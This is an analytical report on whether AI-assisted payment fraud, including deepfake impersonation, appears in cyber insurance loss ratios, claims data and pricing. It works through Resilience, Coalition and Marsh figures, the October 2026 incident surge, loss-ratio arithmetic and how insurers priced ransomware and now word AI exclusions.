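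Resilience describes such a case. The finance chief of a small financial services firm joined a Teams meeting without video, where AI-generated voices of the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussed an urgent acquisition. The finance chief wired the money as instructed. Resilience had the transfer recalled and the bank returned all of it, so there was no stolen money for an insurer to cover even though the deception had worked.

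The second statement is a judgement about how the frauds worked. Resilience doesn't count how many involved AI or compare the success of those frauds with that of others. Its main evidence is the rise from 17.7% to 85.3%, which the fall in vendor losses can explain even if criminals became no more convincing. Resilience may still be right that voices and emails have become more believable. But it says elsewhere in the report that none of the period's losses needed AI to happen, which, taken literally, would mean a real-world uplift of zero.

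Allianz would answer that AI losses are recorded under other labels, as Hinton reports. Resilience's transfer frauds are an obvious place to look for them. But the cost of those frauds per policy didn't rise, so relabelling them as AI losses would show how often criminals use AI without showing any extra harm.

### The surge of autumn 2026

Cyber incidents rose much faster in October 2026. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that clients of the insurance broker Marsh had 105 incidents in the last two weeks of that month, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May.

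The ratio is 2.2. If the incidents were independent, the standard error of its logarithm would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{105} + \frac{1}{48}} \approx 0.17$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 3.1. Incidents in a wave of attacks are not independent, however. With as much clustering as in the previous section's example of one campaign a year, the interval would widen to about 1.1 to 4.4.

Both intervals are valid only if Marsh chose the two fortnights before seeing the numbers. It may have picked late October because it was unusually bad, or late May because it was quiet. The same fortnight in October 2025 would have been a better comparison, since it would have removed any seasonal pattern. Marsh also didn't say how many clients it had, but that matters less, because the ratio would still be 2.0 after allowing for a 10% increase in clients since May.

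Other sources make it unlikely that the increase was just an artifact of the dates compared. Sano reports that Tokio Marine, one of Japan's largest insurers, received three times its usual number of cyber notifications in October. Claims at its rival Sompo were 2.5 times the average for the year to September.

Companies that investigate and contain attacks were also overwhelmed. Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) surveyed 16 response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported sharp increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise at 30% to 100%. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, said requests to investigate suspected breaches had tripled.

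These firms' experiences differed, though. According to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026), Sygnia's October total was three times that of a year earlier, while some other providers stayed near last year's levels. Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) also notes that not all firms agree. In the Reuters survey, some firms compared October with the previous October and others with the rest of 2026, so their figures don't share a baseline.

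The number of victims turned away exaggerates the change. Suppose a firm can take 100 cases a month. If 102 companies ask for help, it rejects two. If 130 ask, it rejects 30, so rejections rise fifteenfold while requests rise by 27%. A rejected company will also call another firm, so one attack adds two requests to the industry's total.

Even allowing for all this, a large increase in attacks is the best explanation, because brokers, insurers and response firms on several continents saw the rise in the same month. A change in policy wording or in one company's customers could not have produced that.

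### Intrusions, notifications and paid losses

AI probably contributed to the October surge as well. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, told Reuters that a significant number of the incidents could be attributed to AI, referring to attackers who use AI tools to find vulnerabilities. Reuters also reported that governments in Europe took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

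But these reports describe intrusions, in which criminals get into computers through software flaws or weak login controls, not payment fraud. AI that is good at finding flaws in code doesn't necessarily make a false invoice more persuasive. Sano links the Japanese claims to unauthorised access and leaks of personal data, and most of the firms in the Reuters survey work on breaches. None of the reports includes an October figure for fraudulent transfers.

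On 29 October hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about twice the losses that American victims of business email compromise reported to the FBI for all of 2025. An analyst who put this theft in the same category as losses from deceived employees would find a huge rise in "fraud" that came from a single hack.

Intrusions may still lead to payment fraud later, because criminals who have copied a company's invoices and correspondence can write more believable requests to its customers. If the October break-ins have this effect, funds transfer claims should rise, probably in early 2027. Checking for that rise would be a useful test of the connection if insurers reported the claims by type and date of loss.

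The surge was also in notifications, most of which cost insurers little. Sano reports that it had not yet significantly reduced the Japanese insurers' earnings. A Tokio Marine executive expected some effect on the year's results, but thought losses would stay within the company's original plan.

This is partly because the surge would have to continue for several months, or bring unusually expensive claims, to change an annual loss figure much. One month at three times the normal rate adds two months' worth of notifications, which raises a year's total by 17%. At 2.5 times the normal rate, as at Sompo, the increase is 12.5%. Costs also take time to appear. Schnur said that companies were taking longer to contain attacks, and victims who can't find a response firm may suffer more damage in the meantime.

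News of attacks can prompt more notifications. Sompo said that enquiries about higher limits or additional cover had tripled, so its customers were paying attention. Some of them may have reported suspicious activity that they would have ignored in the spring. The share of October notifications that end in a payment will show how much of the surge came from such reports. If Tokio Marine normally pays on 30% of notifications but pays on only 10% of October's, a tripling of notifications would have produced the usual number of paid claims.

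| Source | What rose | Rival explanations | What it implies about AI and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, 2025 | Frequency of business email compromise, by 15% | Phishing kits that don't need AI | Losses from payment fraud fell, so any effect of AI was smaller than the forces reducing them |
| Woods, late 2025 and 2026 | Frequency of business email compromise, by 30% and still rising | Tycoon2FA and other services, a few large campaigns | AI may be increasing break-ins, with an unknown effect on thefts |
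| Chubb, 2025 | Average loss at mid-size and large US companies | Lawsuits, business interruption | Very little without figures by crime |
| Resilience, 2024 to 2026 | Social engineering's share of losses, from 17.7% to 85.3% | Collapse of vendor losses, extortion, immature claims | Transfer fraud cost about the same per policy as two years earlier |
| Marsh, October 2026 | Incidents, to 2.2 times the May level | Choice of dates, waves of attacks | AI probably helped intruders, but the count doesn't isolate payment fraud |
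| Tokio Marine and Sompo, October 2026 | Notifications and claims, to 3 and 2.5 times normal | More reporting after publicity | The same, and with little effect on earnings so far |
| Response firms, October 2026 | Breaches, by 30% to 100% at many firms | Different baselines, victims who call several firms | A real surge in intrusions, with no measure of stolen payments |

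## What a rising loss ratio shows

The loss ratio of the US cyber insurance market, which is incurred losses divided by premium earned, rose from 48.7 per cent in 2024 to 53.0 per cent in 2025. That means insurers paid or set aside 53 cents in 2025 for every dollar of premium they earned. Hinton reports that this was the highest figure since the wave of ransomware during the pandemic. The ratio covers far more companies than any single insurer's report, but it rises when insurance gets cheaper as well as when criminals take more.

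### Losses, prices and the mix of policies

Premium is exposure multiplied by price. With exposure $X$, claim frequency $f$, severity $s$ and price $p$ per unit of exposure,

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{X \times f \times s}{X \times p} = \frac{f \times s}{p}$$

Selling more policies of the same kind doesn't change the loss ratio, because losses and premiums rise in proportion, but a change in price does. At AM Best's average premium of $2,287 for a primary policy, the 2025 ratio of 57% for these policies means about $1,300 of losses per policy. If the price fell 5% and losses stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 60%. If AI fraud raised losses by 10% and insurers also raised prices by 10%, the ratio would stay at 57%.

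A change in the mix of policies can also raise the loss ratio. Suppose primary policies have a ratio of 57% and endorsements one of 19%. If endorsements shrink from 20% to 10% of premium, the combined ratio rises from 49.4% to 53.2%, although neither type's ratio has changed. The ratio can rise in a similar way when well-protected companies leave the market. In *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market* (Mixides, 2026), Fred Eslami of AM Best says that large companies with sophisticated defences have been moving their cyber cover to captives, which are insurers they own themselves. The NAIC supplement doesn't include that cover.

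### Paid losses, incurred losses and lawyers

An insurer that earns $100 million in premium, pays $20 million on claims and sets aside another $30 million has a paid loss ratio of 20% and an incurred loss ratio of 50%. If it then raises its estimate of the cost of lawsuits from an earlier year by $4 million, the current year's incurred ratio rises by four percentage points without any new incident.

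The 4.3-point rise in the market's loss ratio equals about $320 million on 2025 premium of $7.46 billion. Some of that could have come from revisions to old claims. A specialist quoted by Insurance Times warns that losses from 2023 and 2024 are still accumulating, especially in the United States.

The gap between paid and incurred losses is a clue to what caused the losses. Surplus lines insurers, which have more freedom over prices and policy wording than licensed ("admitted") insurers, have had lower paid loss ratios than admitted insurers since 2021, but their incurred loss ratio was higher in 2025, at 55.9 against 50.2 for admitted insurers. Christopher Graham of AM Best told Mixides that surplus lines insurers may be taking on business whose losses take longer to settle. Slower settlement seems to fit lawsuits better than payment fraud, which companies usually discover and report quickly.

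Defence costs also increase the effect of lawsuits on the loss ratio. The ratios that NAIC publishes for individual insurers include "defense and cost containment", mainly the cost of fighting claims against policyholders. If an insurer spends $2 million on lawyers and wins, the $2 million still raises its loss ratio. A claim for a stolen payment needs an adjuster but seldom a defence lawyer. Two loss ratios are comparable only if both include defence costs or both leave them out.

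### How much of the rise came from lower prices

The ratio rose by 8.8% in relative terms (53.0 divided by 48.7). The change in loss cost, meaning losses per unit of exposure, is then

$$\text{change in loss cost} = 1.088 \times (1 + \text{change in price}) - 1$$

If prices fell 5%, that alone would have raised the loss ratio from 48.7 to 51.3, and loss cost would have to rise only about 3.4% to bring it to 53.0. The 5% is an assumption, so this estimate still needs a measured price change.

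Premium per policy fell 21%, from about $1,620 to $1,280, but this doesn't measure the change in price, because the fall came mostly from insurers adding so many cheap endorsements. A better measure compares the price of the same policies before and after renewal. Marsh's *US Insurance Market Rates* (2025) does this and shows that US cyber prices fell 3% in the second quarter of 2025. Marsh's *Global commercial insurance rates fall 4% in Q4 2025* (2026) also shows a 3% fall for the fourth quarter.

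Prices in 2024 also matter, because insurers earn premium over the term of a policy. If sales of one-year policies are spread evenly, half of the premium earned in 2025 came from policies sold in 2024. NAIC reports a 5% fall in US prices for the last quarter of 2024, so earned prices probably fell by 3% to 5% on average.

Other sources report larger cuts. Sam Tashima, who chairs the American Academy of Actuaries' cyber committee, cites a 6.8% fall in the first half of 2025 at Beazley, which also sells outside the United States. Quarterly member surveys by the brokers' association CIAB show cyber premiums falling 2.1% in the first quarter of 2025 (CIAB, 2025), 1.5% in the second (CIAB, *Commercial Property/Casualty Market Index*, 2025), 2.6% in the third (Insurance Journal, *‘Clear Soft Market Conditions’ for Commercial P/C Lines in Q3, Says CIAB*, 2025) and 3.3% in the fourth (West, *Q4 2025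 Showed Softest Market Conditions Since 2017*, 2026). The survey asks for the change since the previous quarter, so taken literally, the four falls compound to 9.2%.

| Price change | Basis | Ratio from the price change alone | Change in loss cost needed to reach 53.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3% | Marsh, 2025 renewals | 50.2 | +5.6% |
| −5% | NAIC, end of 2024 | 51.3 | +3.4% |
| −6.8% | Beazley, first half of 2025 | 52.3 | +1.4% |
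| −9.2% | CIAB, four quarters compounded | 53.6 | −1.2% |

The figure in the last row is almost certainly too large. Brokers whose clients renew once a year probably compare each price with the same client's price a year earlier. If so, the price falls should be averaged, which gives 2.4%, rather than compounded. Even if prices did fall 9.2% over the year, the cuts made in late 2025 affected little of the premium earned that year.

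That leaves a rise in loss cost of roughly 3% to 6%, which may have causes other than more crime. Insurers and brokers told Dyson (2026) that insurers were widening their cover as prices fell, which would also raise losses.

### Where the ratio rose

The market's loss ratio rose mainly because of primary policies, whose ratio rose about eight points to 57%. Primary policies bring in 63.7% of premium, so their rise added about five points to the market's ratio, more than its total increase. The ratio for excess policies fell slightly to 52%. The ratio for endorsements nearly doubled, from 10.2% to 19.1%, but this added only about a third of a point to the market's ratio because endorsements bring in 3.9% of premium.

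Payment fraud would produce this pattern, because with sublimits of $250,000 or less, a stolen payment will rarely reach an excess policy. But so would any other loss small enough to stay within the primary limit, including a modest lawsuit. Claims from very large lawsuits may also take years to appear in the excess figures.

Individual insurers' loss ratios vary too much to reflect a common trend in crime. In 2025 they ranged from under 4% at Starr, down from 96% the year before, to 88% at Berkshire Hathaway. If Starr's premium stayed near its 2024 level of $255 million, its incurred losses fell by about $235 million, enough to lower the whole market's ratio by roughly three percentage points. Such a swing could come from a few very large claims in 2024, or from a later decision that those claims would cost less than expected, but not from a change in the number of deceived employees.

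Beazley's transfer of offshore business to the United States affected the premium total and also held down the rise in the market's loss ratio. Beazley's US premium tripled to $571 million, and its loss ratio was only 16%. Without Beazley in either year, the market's ratio would have risen 6.3 points, from about 49.8% to 56.1%, instead of 4.3 points. After a 5% price cut, that implies a 7% rise in loss cost instead of 3.4%. The correction is probably somewhat too large because it uses written premium in place of earned premium, and Beazley may not yet have earned all the premium on the business it moved.

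The 16% figure also isn't a good guide to how Beazley's customers fared. Tashima cites a loss ratio of 48.5% in Beazley's own accounts for the first half of 2025. The claims on older policies may have stayed with the offshore company.

### AM Best's explanation

AM Best attributes the rising ratio to falling prices and a shift towards third-party claims, which other people bring against a policyholder. These claims rose 30% across the market in 2025, nearly 40% at surplus lines insurers and 12% at admitted ones, according to Risk & Insurance. Law firms collect data about a breach and contact the people affected, sometimes before the company has told them. Mixides adds that class actions have become more frequent, with fewer claimants in each, which would help explain why the losses fell on primary policies and not excess ones.

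When an employee pays an impostor, the company normally makes a first-party claim, which is for its own loss. Since all claims rose 20% and third-party claims rose 30%, first-party claims must have risen less than 20%. AM Best mentions criminals who combine fake caller numbers with deepfakes of executives, but it describes this as an emerging threat that could lengthen the time losses take to settle, not as the reason for the 2025 result.

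This is decent evidence that lawsuits contributed, but it does little to rule out fraud. NAIC's form separates first-party from third-party claims but not fraud from other causes, so an analyst using it could detect a surge in lawsuits but not a surge in employees being deceived. Coalition's figures are more informative about fraud. Its losses per policy from email and payment fraud fell 28% in the year the market's loss ratio rose.

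### How one large event can hide a change in fraud

Suppose AI raised losses from fraudulent transfers by 25%. If these losses made up 9% of all cyber losses, as at Resilience in early 2026, the market's loss ratio would rise by 1.1 points. If they made up a third, as at Coalition in 2025, it would rise by 4.0 points, which is nearly the whole of the 2025 rise.

A single event can add as much to the ratio. One point is about $75 million. Tashima notes that AT&T settled lawsuits over its 2024 data breach for $177 million. If insurers paid a settlement of that size in full, it would add 2.4 points to one year's ratio, as much as 1,250 transfer frauds at Coalition's average of $141,000. Chubb's average claim from US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue was also nearly seven times as high in 2025 as in 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026).

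When a shared supplier fails, many businesses file claims at once. According to Hinton, three companies run over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025. If an outage cost 10,000 insured businesses $30,000 each, the $300 million total would add four points to the loss ratio. In a year without such an event, the ratio could fall even if fraud increased.

Better defences also push the ratio down. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* says faster detection and response, due partly to AI, have limited the severity of losses.

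### Extracting a fraud signal

An insurer with full access to its own records could still learn something useful from the ratio. In this invented example, the insurer has the same customers in both years but charges them 5% less in the second.

| In millions of dollars, except the ratio | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 100 | 95 |
| All losses | 48 | 53 |
| Loss ratio | 48% | 55.8% |
| Premium at year 1 prices | 100 | 100 |
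| Losses without one vendor's outage | 48 | 47 |
| Losses from payment fraud | 8 | 10 |

The loss ratio rose by 7.8 points. At constant prices it would have risen by five points, and without the outage it would have fallen by one. Fraud losses nevertheless rose by 25%, an increase that the headline ratio does not show.

The analyst can restate premium at constant prices by dividing each policy's premium by one plus the price change since the base year. Outsiders can do this only roughly, because the public price indices don't match the policies in NAIC's data. Marsh's index, for example, leans towards larger accounts, according to Insurance Journal. The sources also disagree about early 2026. AM Best says prices were falling unusually fast, while a Marsh executive told Dyson that US prices were close to flat.

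Fraud can't be separated from other causes of loss in NAIC's data. It can be separated in NetDiligence's pooled claims, but calculating a loss ratio from those claims requires the matching premiums.

Removing large events requires individual claim files. The insurer could count only the first $250,000 of every claim. Because of the usual sublimits on payment fraud coverage, this would leave most payment fraud claims intact while removing most of the cost of a big lawsuit. It wouldn't remove the cost of an outage that caused thousands of small claims, so the insurer would have to identify those claims by supplier.

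Waiting for next year's report won't solve the problem for outsiders either, because NAIC's published ratios don't separate new losses from revisions to old ones.

Public data are therefore enough to correct roughly for prices, but not to take any of the other steps. If the NAIC added a line for fraudulent transfer losses to its form, anyone could calculate a fraud loss ratio for the cyber market, though the ratio would still exclude thefts that insurers pay for under crime policies.

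## How insurers priced earlier cyber risks, and how they now treat AI

An insurer that expects more fraud can raise its prices or narrow its cover before the claims arrive. Prices and policy wording could show an effect of AI earlier than published losses do, if insurers know something outsiders don't. How insurers handled earlier cyber risks, especially ransomware, gives some idea of whether they do.

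### How an insurer builds a cyber premium

Licensed insurers in the United States must file their policy wording and pricing formulas with state regulators, and the public can read the filings. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 sets of filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California from 2007 to 2017. Of the 69 pricing formulas in those filings, 19 charged a flat rate, usually the same for every customer. The other 50 started from a base rate and adjusted it for each company.

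The researchers' slides, also titled *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, include one insurer's flat rate for cover against computer attacks. The insurer assumed that 0.20% of its customers would suffer an attack each year, at an average cost of $49,800, or an expected loss of $99.60 per customer. It wanted to keep 35% of the premium, so it divided the expected loss by 0.65 and charged $153.

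With the other approach, the base rate depends on the size of the company, and the insurer multiplies it by a series of factors:

$$\text{premium} = \text{base rate} \times \text{limit} \times \text{retention} \times \text{industry} \times \text{security controls}$$

The example below combines factors from the slides, which may come from different insurers, and leaves out the retention. Both companies have $150 million in assets and want a $5 million limit.

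| Step | Builder with a current security policy | Hospital without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Limit of $5 million | × 2.987 | × 2.987 |
| Industry | × 0.85 | × 1.20 |
| Security policy | × 0.85 | × 1.15 |
| Premium | $15,100 | $28,900 |

The hospital pays almost twice as much. But the precision of a factor like 2.987 is misleading, because many of the first numbers were based on little evidence. In 56 of the filings, insurers explained to the regulator how they had set their prices. Some used outside surveys and reports, some relied on their underwriters' experience, and some more or less guessed. Others copied competitors or borrowed figures from another kind of insurance. One insurer had received no claims in three years. Another estimated the trend in cyber losses from ten years of claims against people who manage money for others.

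Regulators expected these prices to improve with experience. One told an insurer to record its cyber losses separately, review them every year and file new rates where necessary. Prices adjust with a delay because claims have to arrive and mature before the insurer reviews them and files a new rate, which customers start to pay only when they renew.

### Working back from prices to losses

If a price reflects what an insurer expects to pay, it should be possible to run the formula in reverse. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, tried this with 26 pricing formulas that insurers had filed in California between 2008 and 2018. For a loss $x$, a policy with retention $D$ and limit $L$ pays

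$$I(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < D \\ x - D & \text{if } D \le x \le D + L \\ L & \text{if } x > D + L \end{cases}$$

They assumed that the premium equals the expected payment times a loading factor $\lambda$, which covers the insurer's costs and profit:

$$\text{premium} = \lambda \times E[I(X)]$$

Woods and his co-authors then set the loading, $\lambda$, to 1, as if insurers had no expenses and made no profit. They acknowledge that this overstates losses, but anyone who knows the true loading can divide the estimates by it.

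Comparing prices for different amounts of cover can show how likely insurers think a large loss is. Under one of the formulas, a retailer with $50 million in revenue pays $4,964 for a $1 million limit with a $25,000 retention. Doubling the limit adds 13.2%, or $655. If that is a fair price, the insurer expects to pay an average of $655 a year on the second million, which implies that the retailer has roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance each year of a loss that large.

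Woods and colleagues generated 6,828 such prices for the retailer. For each insurer, a computer searched six families of probability distributions for the one that best reproduced the insurer's prices. Even the family that fit best overall missed the insurers' prices by an average of 22%. The researchers then averaged the 26 best-fitting distributions, hoping the insurers' separate errors would cancel out.

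The average distribution gives the retailer a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million, and an expected loss of $428,000. The expected loss is hard to believe because more than half of it comes from possible losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, at a company with $50 million in revenue. Almost all of these losses come from a single insurer's prices, and including that insurer more than doubled the estimate.

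The average price of liability cover in the sample was $7,211, about a sixtieth of the estimated loss. The rest of the estimate comes from losses above the limits that insurers sell, and their prices contain no information about those losses.

The fraud estimate has the same problem. Ten of the 26 insurers offered cover for fraudulent wire transfers, at an average price of $730, or about 12% of the price of liability cover. Woods and colleagues therefore took 12% of $428,000 to get an expected loss of $51,000 a year. It is safer to use only the price, which suggests that these insurers expected to pay no more than about $730 per policy. Coalition's transfer fraud losses in 2025 were similar, at $592 per policy, although its customers and terms differ.

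### How long ransomware took to reach prices

Ransomware is the best test of whether prices give early warning, because the rise in attacks was large and insurers had to pay for it.

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware complaints to the FBI | 1,493 in 2018 | 3,729 in 2021 |
| First-party claims under dedicated cyber policies | 1,000 in 2015 | Almost 9,000 in 2020 |
| US loss ratio | Under 30% in 2018 | 70% in 2020 |
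| Prices | Fairly steady in 2017 and 2018 | Up by a third in a year by 2021 |
| US brokers who saw insurers offering less cover | 10% in early 2020 | Over 70% in early 2021 |

The figures for claims, loss ratios and available cover come from the broker Howden, as reported in ITPro's *Cyber insurance premiums increased by a third in the last 12 months*. Claims rose ninefold partly because insurers sold more policies. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Cyber Insurance* (2021) that the number of policies grew by about 60% from 2016 to 2019. Even if the number had doubled over Howden's five years, claims per policy would have risen more than fourfold.

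Ransomware already caused a quarter of cyber claims in 2017, according to HealthITSecurity's *GAO*, but prices hardly moved that year or the next. Woods and colleagues found one insurer that cut its filed price sharply in 2018, and another that lowered its price by more than 40% after nine years. Prices clearly rose in 2020. More than half of the brokers in one survey said their clients' prices rose 10% to 30% from the third quarter of that year to the fourth.

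Prices rose about three years after ransomware had become a major cause of claims, and between one and two years after complaints to the FBI began to climb in 2019. Howden wrote that insurers were raising their loss estimates in response to claims, and there is no sign that prices rose before claims did.

Prices may later have risen faster than losses. US cyber premium grew from about $2.8 billion in 2020 to $7.2 billion in 2022, according to Green's *The era of cyber insurance repricing has closed*. By 2024 the loss ratio had dropped below 50%. Either insurers had raised prices more than they needed to, or their new security requirements had reduced losses faster than they expected.

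Those requirements changed at about the same time as prices. In the filings from 2007 to 2017, application forms seldom asked whether a company used two-factor authentication. By 2021 underwriters were examining applicants much more closely, and in February of that year New York's regulator told insurers to encourage their customers to improve security. Insurers used to give discounts for multifactor login, offline backups and software that detects intrusions. The *Cyber Insurance Pricing Guide* from hyperexponential, which sells pricing software, lists all three as conditions of cover on most cyber policies.

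The episode also undermines the fair-price assumption. Premiums were more than three times losses in 2018 but only about 1.4 times losses in 2020. Anyone who estimated losses from prices during those two years would have missed most of the increase in losses.

If AI fraud followed the same timetable, the rise in business email compromise that began in late 2025 would affect insurance prices between late 2026 and late 2028. This assumes the rise becomes expensive enough for insurers to notice, as ransomware did. Payment fraud is a smaller part of most cyber policies than ransomware is.

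### NotPetya and the change in wording

Insurers need much less evidence to change a policy's wording than to change its price. In June 2017 Russian operators released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world through unpatched Windows computers. Several companies claimed for the damage under their property policies, which had been written with fires and storms in mind. Some insurers paid, but others refused, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war. Insurers had not applied that exclusion to a cyber incident before. GAO noted that the resulting lawsuits were still going on almost four years later.

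NotPetya showed insurers how much silent cover they had sold, which arises when a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk by name. The Lloyd's insurance market in London responded by ordering its members to make clear whether their policies covered cyber losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2020 all property reinsurance contracts there had to do so. American insurers also added cyber exclusions to their traditional policies. GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022) reports that insurers were excluding cyberwar and infrastructure failures from cyber policies as well.

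Insurers did all this with very little data. GAO's interviewees described records of cyber losses as scarce, incomplete or poor, and the industry had not agreed on what "cyber war" meant. Nobody could have calculated the yearly probability of another NotPetya, but insurers could see that one event might hit thousands of customers at once and bankrupt an insurer that had never charged for the risk.

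An exclusion is therefore weak evidence of how often something happens. It may only mean that insurers fear a loss they can't limit. Payment fraud is different because criminals mostly steal from one company at a time, and a sublimit caps what the insurer pays for each theft.

### Where the fraud sublimit came from

Romanosky and colleagues found that insurers often divided the policyholder's own losses into groups, each with its own cap and sometimes its own price. Cover for theft by phishing was among the rarer kinds in their sample. By 2018, 10 of the 26 insurers that Woods and colleagues studied were selling wire transfer cover as an extra. In 2021, brokers told GAO that a policy with a $1 million limit might pay only $250,000 for social engineering and wire transfer attacks.

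Insurers first added fraud cover to cyber policies as an extra with a low cap. This made sense for an insurer that didn't know how often employees would fall for a fake invoice. With a cap of $250,000, even if 1% of its customers made the largest possible claim every year, claims would average $2,500 per policy a year. Without a cap, a few transfers of several million dollars could push the average higher.

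The cap also limits what prices can show about AI. If deepfakes doubled the typical theft from $300,000 to $600,000, an insurer with a $250,000 sublimit would pay the same as before and have no reason to charge more. Its price can reflect more frequent thefts, but it can reflect larger ones only up to the cap.

### AI exclusions and deepfake cover

Munich Re has insured companies against declining performance of their AI models since 2018, according to Leung and colleagues. In 2024, Coalition and AXA XL added AI terms to their existing policies. Most of the AI terms insurers have written so far don't concern fraud against policyholders. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND report by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson mentioned earlier (September 2026), found that most insurers neither cover nor exclude AI losses by name. Hinton reports that Romanosky and Robinson identified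 these silent insurers by elimination, and that an insurer can be silent about AI in one kind of policy and explicit in another.

The best-known exclusions come from Verisk, whose standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add Verisk's optional exclusions for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. RAND has no data on how many have done so. These exclusions apply to liability policies, which pay when somebody sues the policyholder, for example over a defamatory advertisement it made with AI. They would not affect a claim for money that an employee sent to an impostor.

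The insurer Berkley went further, with an exclusion for specialty policies that applies to the use, development and deployment of AI, AI-generated content, suppliers' AI, staff training, and what a company tells the public about its AI. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, cites a McKinsey finding that 88% of organisations regularly use AI, so an exclusion this broad could affect almost any customer. The exclusion is still mainly about the policyholder's own AI, but it could affect claims involving fraud indirectly. If shareholders sued a company's directors over a deepfake theft, the insurer might argue that the lawsuit arose from the use of AI, even though it was the criminals who used it.

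Coalition's endorsement of March 2024 is the clearest policy term on criminals' use of AI. It confirms that the policy covers fraudulent transfer instructions that criminals give using deepfakes, as well as security failures caused by AI. The endorsement may be only weak evidence that Coalition expected few such losses. An insurer would hesitate to promise cover for a crime it thought was about to increase sharply, but this promise may have cost Coalition little, since the policy might have paid for many of these thefts anyway and the endorsement is good advertising.

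| Term | Whose AI it concerns | Effect on a claim for a stolen payment |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk's optional exclusions | Mainly the policyholder's | None |
| Berkley's broad exclusion | Mainly the policyholder's | None directly, but it might bar a later lawsuit |
| Coalition's endorsement | Criminals' | Confirms cover for deepfakes |
| AI exclusions in a few crime policies | Depends on the wording | Could remove cover |
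| No mention of AI | Anyone's | Depends on the general terms for deception |

The fourth row matters most for measuring fraud, because the exclusions that IMA reported, though still few, would remove deepfake thefts from the loss data. More often, crime policies don't mention AI, and Leung and colleagues classify these policies as silent cover when criminals use AI as a tool. Their survey compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, but it relied on insurers' public statements, so it doesn't show which claims insurers would pay.

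*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports RAND's warning that policyholders and insurers may dispute cyber and liability claims when policies don't mention AI. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said broad AI exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad.

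The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the problem to shrink. They argue that existing liability policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning it, and that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is more worried and proposes four policy measures to build an AI insurance market. Both works are about insurance for companies that use or build AI, so growth or decline in that market would not show that criminals are stealing more.

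### Falling prices, 2022 to 2026

While AI tools spread, cyber insurance got cheaper. Green reports that US cyber premium stopped growing in 2023 and 2024 even as claims accelerated. Howden estimates that global prices fell 22% from their mid-2022 peak, and US prices kept falling through 2025 even as the loss ratio rose. BIS, an institution owned by the world's central banks, also reports that more insurance is available at lower rates but that market growth has stalled.

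AM Best and Marsh disagree on whether US prices were still falling quickly in early 2026. The attacks of October 2026 may have ended the decline, but brokers publish prices after each quarter ends, so the first figures to include the aftermath will appear in early 2027. Prices would have to rise 28% from Howden's low figure to regain their peak, so even a sharp rise after the attacks would probably leave them below it.

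Falling prices are only weak evidence against a wave of AI fraud, because fraud losses could grow substantially before insurers needed to raise prices. Suppose insurers aim for a loss ratio of 65%, the ratio implied by the flat-rate formula's 35% margin. At a ratio of 53%, total losses could rise by about 23% before insurers missed that target. If payment fraud made up a third of losses, as at Coalition, it could grow by 68% with other losses unchanged before insurers had to raise prices. If it made up 9%, as at Resilience, it could grow to three and a half times its size.

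### Private knowledge or competition?

Insurance prices may be useful evidence because insurers have information nobody else has. They see claims months before they publish anything, and some watch for attacks directly. Coalition, a cyber insurer, writes in *Cyber insurance pricing shouldn't be a secret* that its scans of the internet let it adjust prices before losses appear. Insurers also have a financial reason to price accurately, since one that ignores a real rise in fraud will lose money and one that imagines a rise will lose customers to cheaper rivals. Woods and colleagues compare insurance pricing with prediction markets, where the price of a bet combines what many people know.

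Averaging insurers' prices improves on a single estimate only if the insurers form their views separately. Several told regulators that they had based their rates on a competitor's. In their slides, Romanosky and colleagues paraphrased one insurer's explanation as "We're using someone else's guess." Averaging such a rate with the competitor's counts one opinion twice.

Prices also move for reasons unrelated to losses. From 2016 to 2019, the share of premium that insurers paid out on dedicated cyber policies rose from 16% to 33%, yet prices stayed fairly steady until 2020. Competition is a likely reason, since the number of insurers offering cyber cover grew by about 35% over the same years, according to GAO. Woods and colleagues add that an insurer may deliberately undercharge for cyber cover, either to balance its exposure to natural disasters or to collect claims data.

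Reinsurance can have a similar effect. Suppose an insurer passes half of its premiums and losses to a reinsurer, and the reinsurer pays the insurer a commission of 30% of those premiums. If the reinsurer cuts the commission to 20%, the insurer loses income equal to 5% of its total premiums. It may raise prices by about 5% to compensate, even though its customers' losses haven't changed. A reinsurer eager for business could instead raise the commission, which could lead the insurer to cut prices.

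Competition and capital explain prices since 2022 better than insurers' private knowledge does. Prices fell while claims, the loss ratio and public concern about AI all rose. Insurers may have privately known the increase would be temporary, but they showed little sign of such foresight with ransomware.

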